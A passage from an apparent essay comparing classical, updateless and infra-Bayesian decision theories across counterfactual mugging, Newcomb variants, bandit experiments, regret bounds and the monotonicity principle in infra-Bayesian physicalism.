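Paying looks better to the evidential agent whatever the light shows. With the light on, for example, deciding to pay is evidence that the predictor expected it, and in that case the light could be on only if there was a cheque. But an agent that always pays loses $2,000 on average, because the coin alone determines what is in the box. The evidential agent foresees this loss, so it spends $2,000 to avoid looking, then takes the box for free and loses an average of $1,000 overall. A causal agent looks at the light, ignores it, takes the box without paying and gains an average of $1,000.

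The evidential agent can't blame its loss on worse opportunities, since every agent gets the same coin. But the result doesn't support the classical theory over the updateless one. No policy affects the contents of the box, so an updateless agent never pays for it and also gains $1,000. The evidential agent loses money because it combines evidential reasoning with updating on the light.

Weatherson (2024) observes in *Why ain’t evidentialists rich?* that for almost any pair of theories, somebody can invent a case where one theory does better on average and another case where it does worse. Counting which theory wins most often across many cases would therefore require weights for how common or important each kind of case is, and these are as hard to justify as a prior over Omega and No-mega.

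### Playing more than once

Erica has another argument for comparing averages. If a choice is rational once, she says, it is rational every time the agent faces it, and over many rounds the average return becomes almost certain. Suppose Omega tosses its coin ten times. An agent that always pays will finish ahead unless all ten tosses land tails, which has a one in 1,024 chance of happening.

This doesn't persuade a classical agent to pay. As long as Omega's other predictions don't depend on what the agent does this time, refusing still saves $100 on every request. Both Wells and Gallow's characters keep the rounds separate in this way. Wells stipulates that the agents forget earlier rounds and always believe they are making a single decision. Chloe insists that one choice must not influence later predictions, and says she would reconsider taking both boxes if it did. Under these conditions,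 repetition only turns the expected values into totals and doesn't resolve the dispute.

If the rounds are connected, the disagreement disappears. Suppose Omega predicts that the agent will do whatever it did the last time it was asked. By paying $100 on tails, the agent gets $10,000 for every head before the next tail, which is one head on average. Any classical agent that expects the game to continue will pay, because paying is an ordinary investment in reputation. Nesov ruled out this motive by specifying that Omega would never return.

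So repeated play either reproduces the original dispute or replaces it with an easier problem. It does help clarify who benefits from an average. Someone who owned a thousand agents and collected all their winnings would want them to pay Omega, but an agent that meets Omega only once, on tails, needs some other reason to care about the average.

### Regret against the worst case

Researchers who study learning also have to choose a benchmark, but they make their choice part of the definition of regret. Their simplest model is the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) describes the usual benchmarks. When each arm has a fixed reward distribution, researchers compare the agent's total with what the best arm would have earned on average. When an opponent can change the rewards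 between rounds, they use a more modest benchmark, the best single arm in hindsight, given the rewards the opponent actually set.

Two-boxers also evaluate a choice by holding the opponent's moves fixed. Suppose we score repeated plays of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor by regret, meaning how much more the agent could have got from the same two boxes. The one-boxer gets $1,000,000 a round but could have got $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, so its regret is $1,000. The two-boxer gets $1,000 and would have got nothing by taking only the closed box, so its regret is zero. The two-boxer therefore gets a perfect score, even though it earns $999,000 less each round.

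Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, compare the agent with a guaranteed minimum instead. Each of the agent's hypotheses assigns a credal set of outcomes to every action. Nature can pick a different distribution from the set each time, in response to everything that has happened so far. If f(a) is the worst expected reward that a hypothesis allows for action a, then the agent's regret over T rounds is

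T × max f(a) − (the agent's expected total reward),

taken in whichever environment allowed by the hypothesis makes it largest.

Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.4 a round from the best arm. An agent that earns 0.4 has no regret relative to that hypothesis, even if another arm would have yielded 0.7. But several hypotheses can be true at once, some more specific than others. If the agent also has a true hypothesis that guarantees 0.7, it has to earn about 0.7 in the long run to have low regret on all its hypotheses. When every credal set contains a single distribution, f(a) is the expected reward, and the benchmark becomes the usual one for arms with fixed distributions. This scoring method therefore recovers the classical one, as the update rule does.

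Appel and Kosoy reject hindsight for a practical reason. In many tasks, the agent makes a series of moves in each episode, and researchers can treat its whole plan for the episode as one action. They cite an earlier theorem about a family of such problems, in which regret relative to the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Agents can't be expected to meet that standard, and maximin regret avoids the difficulty. This is a good reason to want a different benchmark, and it doesn't depend on any view about rationality. But it supports maximin regret only to the extent that the agent has reason to care about the worst case.

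Appel and Kosoy's algorithm forecasts outcomes with an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits when the market's forecasts conflict with that hypothesis and the hypothesis is true. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can win more than that total, so the forecasts can't conflict with a true hypothesis for long.

Another bettor, a pessimist, profits when the market expects too much reward. Without the pessimist, the market could forecast 0.9 forever without contradicting the hypothesis that an arm gives a reward of at least 0.7, even if the arm always gave 0.8. The agent then randomizes between actions so that it either does well according to the forecasts or learns something that distinguishes the remaining hypotheses.

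The main result concerns tasks with S states, A actions, and T episodes of H steps each. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new limit on regret and the best earlier one are

new: H × √(S³AT)

earlier: H² × ∛(SAT²).

One of the two factors of H in the earlier bound comes from allowing larger total rewards. The important change is in how the bound depends on T. To halve its average shortfall, the agent needs four times as many episodes under the new bound, compared with eight times as many under the old one. However, the new bound depends more heavily on the number of states. If we remove the extra factor of H and again ignore constants and logarithms, the new bound is better only when T exceeds S⁷A, which is 40 million episodes for 10 states and 4 actions.

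Appel and Kosoy also improve the regret bound for a type of bandit problem that Kosoy had studied earlier. The bound now grows in proportion to the dimension of the hypothesis set instead of the square of that dimension. But their algorithm for tasks with several steps is not computationally efficient, which is awkward for a theory that starts from the limits on what an agent can compute. They leave open whether an efficient algorithm could achieve regret proportional to √T. A fast method exists for a related game, but it requires the agent to see its opponent's moves, and here the agent can't see which distribution nature has picked.

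### Four experiments

In a May 2026 workshop paper, Aryal and colleagues present what they describe as the first proof of concept for an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. The program handles small problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state.

The first experiment tested whether the infra-Bayesian agent could reproduce a Bayesian agent. Both agents played four two-armed bandit problems with the same hypotheses, a uniform prior, and the same random numbers. The infra-Bayesian agent's credal set contained a single distribution, and its regret and choices matched the Bayesian agent's exactly. The mathematics predicts this match, so the experiment mainly shows that the program works.

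In the next experiment, the agent knows only that arm 1 pays off with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process picks new probabilities within these ranges before every pull. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the minimums, 0.3 and 0.4, and always pulls arm 2. It would not switch even if arm 1 paid off much more often, because an opponent could be making that arm look attractive. Aryal and colleagues compared this agent with Bayesian agents that were certain each probability was at a particular end of its range. For example, an agent certain that the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4 pulls arm 1. If they are really 0.3 and 0.8, it loses 0.5 a round relative to the better arm, while the infra-Bayesian agent never loses more than 0.3.

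A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the range would expect 0.5 from arm 1 and 0.6 from arm 2, and so would also pull arm 2. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the ranges don't determine a prior and that a bad prior can lead to the wrong arm. The experiment shows that such priors exist, but it doesn't show any advantage over a sensible one.

The infra-Bayesian agent isn't even the best by the chart's own measure, regret relative to the better arm. An agent that pulled arm 1 with probability 3/8 each round would have an average regret of at most about 0.19 a round, provided that nobody could predict its random choices. But it could earn as little as 0.36 a round, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent is guaranteed 0.4. Maximin maximizes the lowest reward, which is a different goal from minimizing the highest regret, so the ranking of these two agents depends on which goal is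 used to score them.

For Newcomb's problem, the experimenters put $1 in the open box and either $10 or nothing in the closed one. They told the agent all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy α, so it had nothing to learn. Taking one box is worth 10α on average, and taking both is worth 10 × (1 − α) + 1, so one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent took one box above that accuracy and both below it, which matches the calculation. Two-boxing therefore returns when the predictor is close to guessing. With Nozick's original amounts, the threshold would be 0.5005.

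Aryal and colleagues conclude that their agent outperforms classical decision theories, but they ran only the infra-Bayesian agent, compared it with the theoretical optimum, and discussed the causal and evidential agents in words. A causal agent would always take both boxes. With a 90% accurate predictor, it would average $2, while an agent that took one box would average $9. An evential agent would switch to one box at the same predictor accuracy as the infra-Bayesian agent, 0.55, and earn just as much. They say it would do so for the wrong reason, because it misrepresents the causal structure, but the payoffs can't show this. Their chart also sets the optimum at the best policy when the predictor responds to policies, and a causal theorist would reject that benchmark.

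### The trap and what it costs to avoid it

The last experiment is the most informative because the infra-Bayesian agent learns in it and the experimenters also report how much reward it loses by being cautious. One arm gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent doesn't know which. In a safe world, the arms have no other differences. In a risky world, the arm that gives rewards more often also has a small chance of a catastrophe that subtracts 1,000 from the agent's reward. The reported regrets are consistent with a 1% chance of catastrophe and runs of 100 pulls. At that chance, each pull of the risky arm yields 9.6 less on average than a pull of the other arm.

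The Bayesian agent has a prior probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probability to this and considers the worst case, although it uses ordinary probabilities for which arm pays better. These are the results for agents that always choose the arm with the highest value by their own calculation:

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
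|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.04 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 0.04 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.65 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

In the mostly risky setting, a median regret of 9.6 corresponds to one pull of the trapped arm. The misspecified Bayesian pulls it more than 60 times in a typical run, and its results look like those of an agent that keeps pulling until disaster strikes or the run ends. Aryal and colleagues also tried Thompson sampling, in which a Bayesian agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts as if it were true. This barely helped the misspecified agent, whose median regret was still 595.2, and somewhat increased the well-specified agent's median regret, to 28.8.

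The infra-Bayesian agent did no better than the Bayesian with an accurate prior. It did far better than a Bayesian that thought 1% of worlds were risky when 99% were, but that prior is an extreme mistake. Once a Bayesian knows which arm gives more reward, pulling it is worth 0.7 − 10r, where r is its probability that the world is risky. The other arm is worth 0.3, so a Bayesian avoids the trap if r is above 4%. Even a prior of one half, which is far from the true 99%, would have led to the same cautious choice. The comparison shows that caution beats confident optimism where traps are common, but not that an agent needs a credal set to be cautious.

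In the mostly safe setting, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, about a hundred times the Bayesian's. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so the agent pulled that arm 99 times out of 100 in a typical run. It used what it learned about the arms to avoid the better one, since that is where the trap would be. Rare catastrophes don't close the gap, because even if the Bayesian lost the maximum of 960 in every risky world, this would add only 9.6 to its average when 1% of worlds are risky. If we treat the medians as typical, the optimistic Bayesian does better overall until about 6% of worlds are risky. Whether the agent's caution is worthwhile therefore depends on how common risky worlds are, and the agent assigns no probability to that.

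This matters for the demand that a new theory recover the old one's successes. The infra-Bayesian agent's set here contains risky worlds as well as safe ones, so the exact match with the Bayesian no longer applies, and the infra-Bayesian agent does much worse at an easy task that the classical agent handles well. Defenders can correctly reply that nobody told the agent that 99% of worlds were safe, and that it could have used that probability to make the Bayesian's choice. But the agent then matches the old theory's success only after receiving the kind of prior that infra-Bayesians say is usually unavailable. An updateless agent avoids this difficulty here because it uses the same prior as the classical agent and no predictor links the branches.

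Part of the lost reward is due to the experimenters putting safe and risky worlds into a single set, which left the agent with no separate hypothesis that the world was safe. By Appel and Kosoy's benchmark, the agent had almost no regret, because it earned about 0.3 a pull, which is about the most that such a set guarantees. If "the world is safe" were a separate hypothesis, the agent would eventually have to earn close to 0.7 a pull in safe worlds to have low regret on every hypothesis. But it could find out that a world was safe only by pulling the arm that might be trapped, and in a risky world some of those pulls would cause the catastrophe it was trying to avoid.

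## Telling an intended departure from a mistake

We can't tell which theory is wrong just from the fact that a new one contradicts the classical one. It helps to check the new theory against standards its own supporters accept. If it breaks one of those, it contains a mistake. If it breaks only a standard they reject, and they have given a reason for rejecting it, the departure is intended.

Paying Omega passes this test. It breaks only the rule of choosing the best act after conditioning. Updateless theorists have given a reason for rejecting that rule, and paying follows the one they use instead. An updateless agent that accepted Nesov's figures and kept its $100 would be making a mistake, even though a classical theorist would approve of the result.

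Without some restrictions, supporters of a new theory could excuse any embarrassing result by saying they never cared about the standard it breaks. They should therefore have taken a position on the standard before the result came up. Their reason for rejecting the standard must also support the theory's verdict, and not just be convenient elsewhere in the theory.

The test only detects mistakes in applying a standard, so a theory with a terrible standard can pass it. For example, the test can't settle MacAskill's bomb case, because taking the box with the bomb follows correctly from the updateless rule.

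### The bug in the first updateless theory

Wei Dai found a mistake of this kind in his own theory. In his example, Omega copies an agent and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each copy must choose option A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one.

In Dai's first version, each copy took its number as an input and worked out what would follow from each possible output. So copy 1 had to decide what its choosing A would imply about copy 2. Neither of the obvious answers helps:

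- Suppose that if copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 does too. By symmetry, if copy 1 chooses B, so does copy 2. Both options are then worth nothing.
- Suppose that if copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and the other way round. Both options then look equally good, so copy 1 breaks the tie, say by choosing A. Copy 2 runs the same code, reaches the same tie and also chooses A. They get nothing.

Dai's repair was to make the agent choose a complete map from inputs to outputs before it looks at its number:

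| Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two rows tie, but now a shared way of breaking ties is harmless. Neither copy uses its number to choose a row, so both choose the same one, and each then looks up its own entry.

The first version failed by a standard that updateless theorists accept. According to LessWrong's entry on the theory, an updateless agent should behave as if it had made every commitment that it would have liked to make. Before Omega copied it, this agent would have liked to commit its copies to different options. Dai had also described his solutions to other problems as if the agent optimized the whole map, assuming that choosing each output separately would achieve this. When he found a case where it didn't, he didn't need any classical result to see the problem. He changed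 the theory and called this fixing a bug, and he never argued that it was rational to end up with nothing.

One commenter argued that the first version need not fail. Dai's procedure relies on what he called a mathematical intuition, the part of the program that estimates what would follow from each output, and Dai never specified how it works. The commenter set three conditions for it in this game. Its estimates must be certain, they must be right about what happens when the agent gives its actual output, and they must be right about what would have happened if one copy had acted differently while the other acted as before. The commenter worked through every case and found that agents whose intuitions meet these conditions always win. In one case, copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will choose B, and copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will choose A.

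Another participant called an earlier form of this argument cheating, because anyone who can pick the intuition freely can "prove" that an agent acts perfectly in any problem, or as badly as possible. He also thought the certainty was unreasonable, since the mirror image of the winning intuition meets the conditions equally well and nothing in the problem favours either. His criticism seems right, and it shows a weakness in testing a theory by its own standards. If supporters leave an essential part of the theory unspecified, they can specify it after seeing each problem, and nothing will count as a mistake. Dai's repair removes that freedom here, because the copies no longer need a view about how one copy's choice bears on the other's.

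The repair works because the copies share their code and their goals. Dai also considered two agents with the same code but different goals. If they choose different options, one gets 4 and the other 5. If they choose the same option, both get nothing. Each agent would rather be the one that gets 5, so no single map is best for both. Dai suspected that reasoning about correlations between agents might be unable to solve such problems in general. If two updateless agents fail to coordinate here, their failure is hard to call a mistake by their theory's standard, because the theory doesn't specify how agents should divide a gain.

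### How a false prediction loses its probability

One infra-Bayesian treatment of Newcomb-like problems formally specifies both what the agent does and what the best policy would be, so readers can check one against the other. It removes the probability of a branch that contradicts a prediction, whereas Nirvana assigns that branch infinite utility.

Every outcome has a loss between 0, the best, and 1, the worst. The agent wants to minimize the highest expected loss that Murphy can impose. A round goes as follows:

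1. Murphy picks the policy that Omega predicts. The agent assigns no probabilities to this choice.
2. While the agent acts as predicted, the ordinary probabilities of the problem determine what it sees next.
3. If the agent acts differently, the branch contradicts itself and its probability falls to zero. The other branches keep the probabilities they had.
4. When the round ends, Murphy picks a prediction for the next one.

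The probabilities that remain may sum to less than one, and infra-Bayesians interpret the missing part as the probability of a logical contradiction. A branch with no probability adds nothing to the expected loss, so it is as good for the agent as the best outcome. Murphy therefore has a reason to avoid predictions that the agent would contradict.

For counterfactual mugging, a gain of $10,000 has a loss of 0, paying $100 has a loss of 1, and ending with $0 has a loss of 1 − 100/10,100, or about 0.990. In each sum below, the first term is for heads and the second for tails, when Omega asks for the money:

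| Agent's policy | Omega predicts payment | Omega predicts refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.495 + 0 = 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Refuse | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.495 + 0.495 = 0.990 | 0.990 |

The agent pays. On this scale, a loss of 0.5 corresponds to $4,950 and a loss of 0.990 to $0, so the result matches the calculation updateless theorists make before the toss.

The same method leads an agent to refuse to pay in a problem called XOR blackmail. A house has a 1% chance of having termites, which would cost its owner $1 million. A blackmailer who knows whether it has them, and can predict what the owner will do, sends a letter only if exactly one of these statements is true: there are no termites and the owner will pay $1,000, or there are termites and the owner won't pay. An evidential agent that receives the letter pays, because paying is evidence that there are no termites.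 But a policy of paying costs 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, while a policy of refusing costs $10,000. The infra-Bayesian agent calculates worst-case losses, in millions of dollars, of 0.01099 for paying and 0.01 for refusing, so it refuses, as a causal agent would.

In both problems, the agent does as well as the best policy could do with a correct prediction. The infra-Bayesian treatment defines optimal policies this way, so its supporters accept this standard.

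### The box that stays empty

The agent can fail by this standard in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The smaller box always contains $1,000. Omega, a perfect predictor, puts $1 million in the larger box only if it predicts that the agent would take that box alone after seeing it full. The loss is 0 for getting $1 million, 0.999 for getting $1,000, and 1 for getting nothing.

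| If the large box is empty | If it is full | Loss with a correct prediction | Infra-Bayesian worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | 0 | 1 |
| Take one | Take both | 1 | 1 |
| Take both | Take one | 0 | 0.999 |
| Take both | Take both | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Two policies earn the million, but the lowest loss that the infra-Bayesian agent can guarantee is 0.999. Suppose the agent plans to take only the large box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. Murphy can make Omega falsely predict that the agent would take both boxes if the large one were full. Omega then leaves the large box empty, so the agent takes both. The prediction is never shown to be false, because the agent would contradict it only if the large box were full.

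As a result, the agent is indifferent between that plan and a plan to take both boxes whatever it sees, although the first makes a million dollars and the second makes a thousand.

The agent does better in the opposite version, where Omega leaves the large box empty only if it predicts that the agent would take both on seeing it empty. The infra-Bayesian agent chooses the best policy, which is to take only the large box if it is empty and both if it is full, and this earns $1,001,000. If Murphy shows it an empty box, it takes only that box, which contradicts the prediction and eliminates the branch. The agent can eliminate a bad situation through how it would act there, but it can't bring about a good one this way.

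The full-box result is therefore a mistake by the supporters' own standard. They describe it as an inconsistency between the model and the problem, and none of them has defended taking both boxes as the better plan when the box is full. It is still a mistake even though it agrees with the classical theory. Causal and evidential agents take both boxes when they see a full one, and the infra-Bayesian agent may do the same, but only because it doesn't expect to see a full box.

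### Pseudocausality

Infra-Bayesians have identified a condition, pseudocausality, that excludes the full-box problem. Let π\* be an optimal policy, and let C(π\*) be the set of histories in which every act is one that π\* would choose. A problem is pseudocausal if it has some optimal policy π\* such that

every policy whose possible histories all lie in C(π\*) is also optimal.

Any policy worse than π\* should differ from it in at least one situation that arises under the worse policy. The full-box problem breaks this condition. An agent that would always take both boxes only ever sees an empty box. An agent following π\* would also take both on seeing an empty box, so the two policies differ only when the box is full, which never happens under the worse policy. The other optimal policy, always taking one box, fails the condition in the same way.

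The main theorem is about an agent that repeatedly faces a pseudocausal problem. As the agent's discounting of later rounds shrinks toward zero, the lowest loss it can guarantee in the infra-Bayesian model approaches the loss of the best policy in the original problem. Any family of policies that becomes optimal in the model also becomes optimal in the original problem.

The proof depends on how quickly Murphy uses up the available probability. Murphy can make the best policy do worse than it should in a round only by making a prediction that the agent has a chance of contradicting, and each such prediction removes at least a fixed share of the remaining probability. If at most 90% survives each time, at most about 0.5% is left after 50 such predictions. If Murphy spoils only a few rounds, the average over a long run hardly changes, and if Murphy spoils many, the losses carry almost no weight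 because so little probability remains.

A little noise in the predictor brings the full-box problem within the theorem. Suppose that Omega sometimes fills the box even for an agent that would take both, with probability ε. If Murphy keeps making the false prediction, a full box appears now and then, the agent takes it alone, and that branch disappears. With payoffs rescaled to include $1,001,000 as the best outcome, the average loss over n rounds is about

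0.999 × (1 − ε)ⁿ.

At ε = 1%, this is 0.37 over 100 rounds and less than 0.0001 over 1,000. Murphy does better by predicting correctly in most rounds, so the agent's loss approaches 0.001, the loss from getting $1 million. Always taking both boxes has a guaranteed loss of about 0.99 however long the game lasts, so the agent learns to leave the $1,000.

### Is the exclusion principled?

Pseudocausality seems to be more than an excuse, because it explains why the full-box version fails while the empty-box version and counterfactual mugging succeed, and a theorem covers every problem that satisfies it. Real predictors also make mistakes, so a failure that requires a perfect predictor might seem unimportant.

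But noise helps only an agent that plays many times. In a single round with a noisy predictor, the plan to take one box when the box is full still ties with the plan to take both, and Nesov's Omega comes only once. The number of rounds needed also grows as the predictor improves. If Omega wrongly fills the box once in a million rounds, it takes about a million rounds for the surviving probability of a persistent false prediction to fall to 37%. Noise also helps only if Omega sometimes wrongly fills the box. If its only mistake is to leave the box empty for some agents that would have taken just that box, Murphy's false prediction still never produces a full box, and the agent never gets a chance to contradict it.

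An agent that adopted the better plan would find a full box in the first round, but the infra-Bayesian model gives it no reason to prefer that plan. So the claim that no agent can learn from a box it never sees is a weak defence of excluding the full-box problem from the theorem. The exclusion is reasonable because the theorem doesn't hold there, but it doesn't make the agent's choice in that problem correct.

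### When nothing can be bad

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel extended their theory to agents that regard themselves as part of the physical world. An ordinary learning agent describes the world through its own inputs, which makes some absurd hypotheses look simple. Kosoy gives the example of an AI with a towel over its camera. "Physics changes whenever every pixel is black" is a short hypothesis about the camera's input, but it is extremely contrived as a hypothesis about the universe. A physicalist agent instead describes the universe as a whole and looks for places where its own program is running.

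Such an agent's values depend on which programs the universe runs and on their results. In the original theory, these values had to satisfy the monotonicity principle, under which, roughly, running more programs is never worse. Kosoy illustrated it with an agent that cares only about being in a red room and being in a green room. Having both experiences must be the best case and having neither the worst, whatever the agent thinks of red. More generally, the destruction of the universe is always the worst possible outcome, and creating another world can never do harm on balance.

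The principle comes from combining maximin with uncertainty about what is running. To work out which programs the universe runs, the theory uses a calculation called the bridge transform, and in its original form the result always leaves open that the universe is running every program. Suppose that one program produces suffering worth −10 and another produces pleasure worth +1, and that running a program twice counts no more than running it once. The agent can run both programs or neither:

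| | Nothing else is running | Suffering is already running elsewhere | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run neither | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Run both | −9 | −9 | −9 |

A maximin agent runs both. If it refrains, Murphy can assume that the suffering exists anyway, so adding it doesn't make the worst case any worse. The pleasure does count, because Murphy will never assume that it exists elsewhere.

*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* gives a more vivid case, in which the agent creates a person and tortures them for a hundred years so that a child can have an ice cream. The post attributes the problem to infra-Bayesianism in general, provided that each further copy of the same suffering adds less harm than the last. This assumption is plausible for simulations. A computer that double-checks every step is in effect running the program twice, which hardly seems twice as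 bad. If every copy in the table added another −10, the worst case of running both programs would be −19, and the agent would refuse.

A reply defending the theory points out that the argument also assumes that the agent's uncertainty allows anything at all to be running somewhere. According to the reply, physicalism assumes this because hypotheses then behave well mathematically when the agent refines its picture of the world. The reply conjectures that this matters for learning, but admits that nobody knows whether it is necessary.

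This supports the assumption but not the verdict, because it doesn't explain why an agent should be willing to create suffering. Updateless theorists who pay Omega can say what they think the classical rule leaves out, but there is no similar explanation for this verdict.

Kosoy has treated the principle as a problem for her theory, not as an insight about value. In her comments on *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, she called its apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. When a reader asked how the theory could then describe people, who easily imagine outcomes worse than death, she began her answer with "I don't know". Every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* reports that she sometimes considered accepting the principle, on the grounds that an AI would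 have better things to make than suffering. Even this defence assumes that the AI has alternatives, and it doesn't claim that suffering is harmless.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), which credits Kosoy with the mathematics, calls the principle the theory's "biggest limitation" and fixes it by replacing the original bridge transform with a conservative one. Roughly, the new transform starts from the possibilities in which the universe runs as few programs as the agent's beliefs allow. An agent using it can therefore conclude that a program isn't running, and can count starting one as a harm.

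The repair has a drawback, which the post explains in a footnote. With the conservative transform, an agent that narrows down its beliefs may have to consider new possibilities about which computations are running, which never happens with the original transform. Suppose a single computation has two possible answers, 1 and 2, and the universe has only one possible physical state. An agent that knows nothing about the answer concludes that the universe isn't running the computation. If it then rules out 2, it concludes that the universe is running the computation, a possibility it had previously excluded. It is unclear how much this matters, because the theory still lacks an account of how physicalist agents learn, which the post describes as the biggest remaining gap.

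Physicalism also contains a clearly intended departure. If you replace the agent's set of distributions with a single prior, the original bridge transform breaks down and implies, more or less, that every program is always running. A check for classical special cases would flag this, but Kosoy has a reason for it. Asking whether the universe runs a program makes sense, she argues, only if the agent is uncertain about the program's result in a way that no probability captures. For example, she says that the answer to whether the universe is running 2 + 2 is always yes.

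### Two routes to one verdict

An unusual verdict is less likely to be a mistake in one theory if people who started from different problems also reach it. Updateless theorists started from problems involving predictors, while Kosoy and Appel started from agents whose priors exclude the truth. Kosoy told Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* that the behaviour of her and Appel's agent turned out to be "more or less equivalent" to functional decision theory. She also acknowledged that the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler had already described an equivalent update rule in different mathematical terms.

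As Kosoy notes, an agent that Omega simulates can't simulate Omega in return, so a predictor is an environment that the agent can't fully model. The problems that infra-Bayesians and updateless theorists worked on therefore overlapped, which makes their agreement look less like luck. Kosoy also lists the handling of Newcomb-like cases among the theory's contributions, and infra-Bayesians compared their results with the best policy throughout. A method developed with the desired answers in view provides weaker confirmation than one that produces them unexpectedly.

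Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is better evidence that the infra-Bayesian update isn't just an artifact of its notation. But that evidence is about updating a set of distributions, and doesn't by itself imply that anyone should pay Omega.

The classical side can also cite agreement between two theories, since causal and evidential decision theorists both refuse to pay Omega. But they agree because both condition on the result of the toss, just as updateless theorists and infra-Bayesians agree because both keep to a policy they evaluated beforehand. When two theories share the disputed assumption, their agreement is little evidence that it is true.

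### Describing the problem another way

A correct verdict shouldn't depend on how we describe the problem, but the verdicts of Dai's first theory did. If we describe his copying game as a single choice between pairs of acts, the theory picks a winning pair, but if we describe it as two choices by copies of one program, the copies can end up with nothing.

The infra-Bayesian verdict on the full box also changes with the description. In the formal treatment above, the agent eliminates a false prediction only by acting against it in a situation that actually arises. Infra-Bayesians can also write what they call acausal hypotheses, which compare the agent's whole policy with the predicted one. An agent that would take one box from a full box then rules out every prediction to the contrary, even if it never sees the full box. In counterfactual mugging, the agent pays Omega without this stronger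 description, whether contradictions receive infinite utility or contradictory branches lose their probability. This suggests that the full-box failure comes from the way the model represents predictions, and that the verdict to pay Omega doesn't.

But it can be hard to agree on which descriptions are equivalent. Dai wrote decision problems as computer programs, and in his program for Newcomb's problem, Omega runs the agent's own code, S. A critic proposed a version where Omega instead runs S1, a fixed piece of code that happens to be identical to S. Both programs produce the same history when they run. But in the critic's version, the prediction stays the same if we suppose that S gives a different output, so Dai's procedure recommends taking both boxes. The critic worried that updateless theorists had assumed their conclusion by choosing the first program.

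The two programs differ in what would have happened if the agent had chosen otherwise. Causal theorists and one-boxers disagree about this, so neither side will accept the other's program as a harmless change of notation. Counterfactual mugging is clearer, because the problem statement specifies what Omega does under each policy, and a program with a fixed prediction would leave out something both sides accept. Even so, both sides' verdicts stay the same when the description changes. If a classical theorist swaps heads and tails, rescales the payoffs or writes Omega as a program, an agent that conditions on being asked for the money will still refuse.
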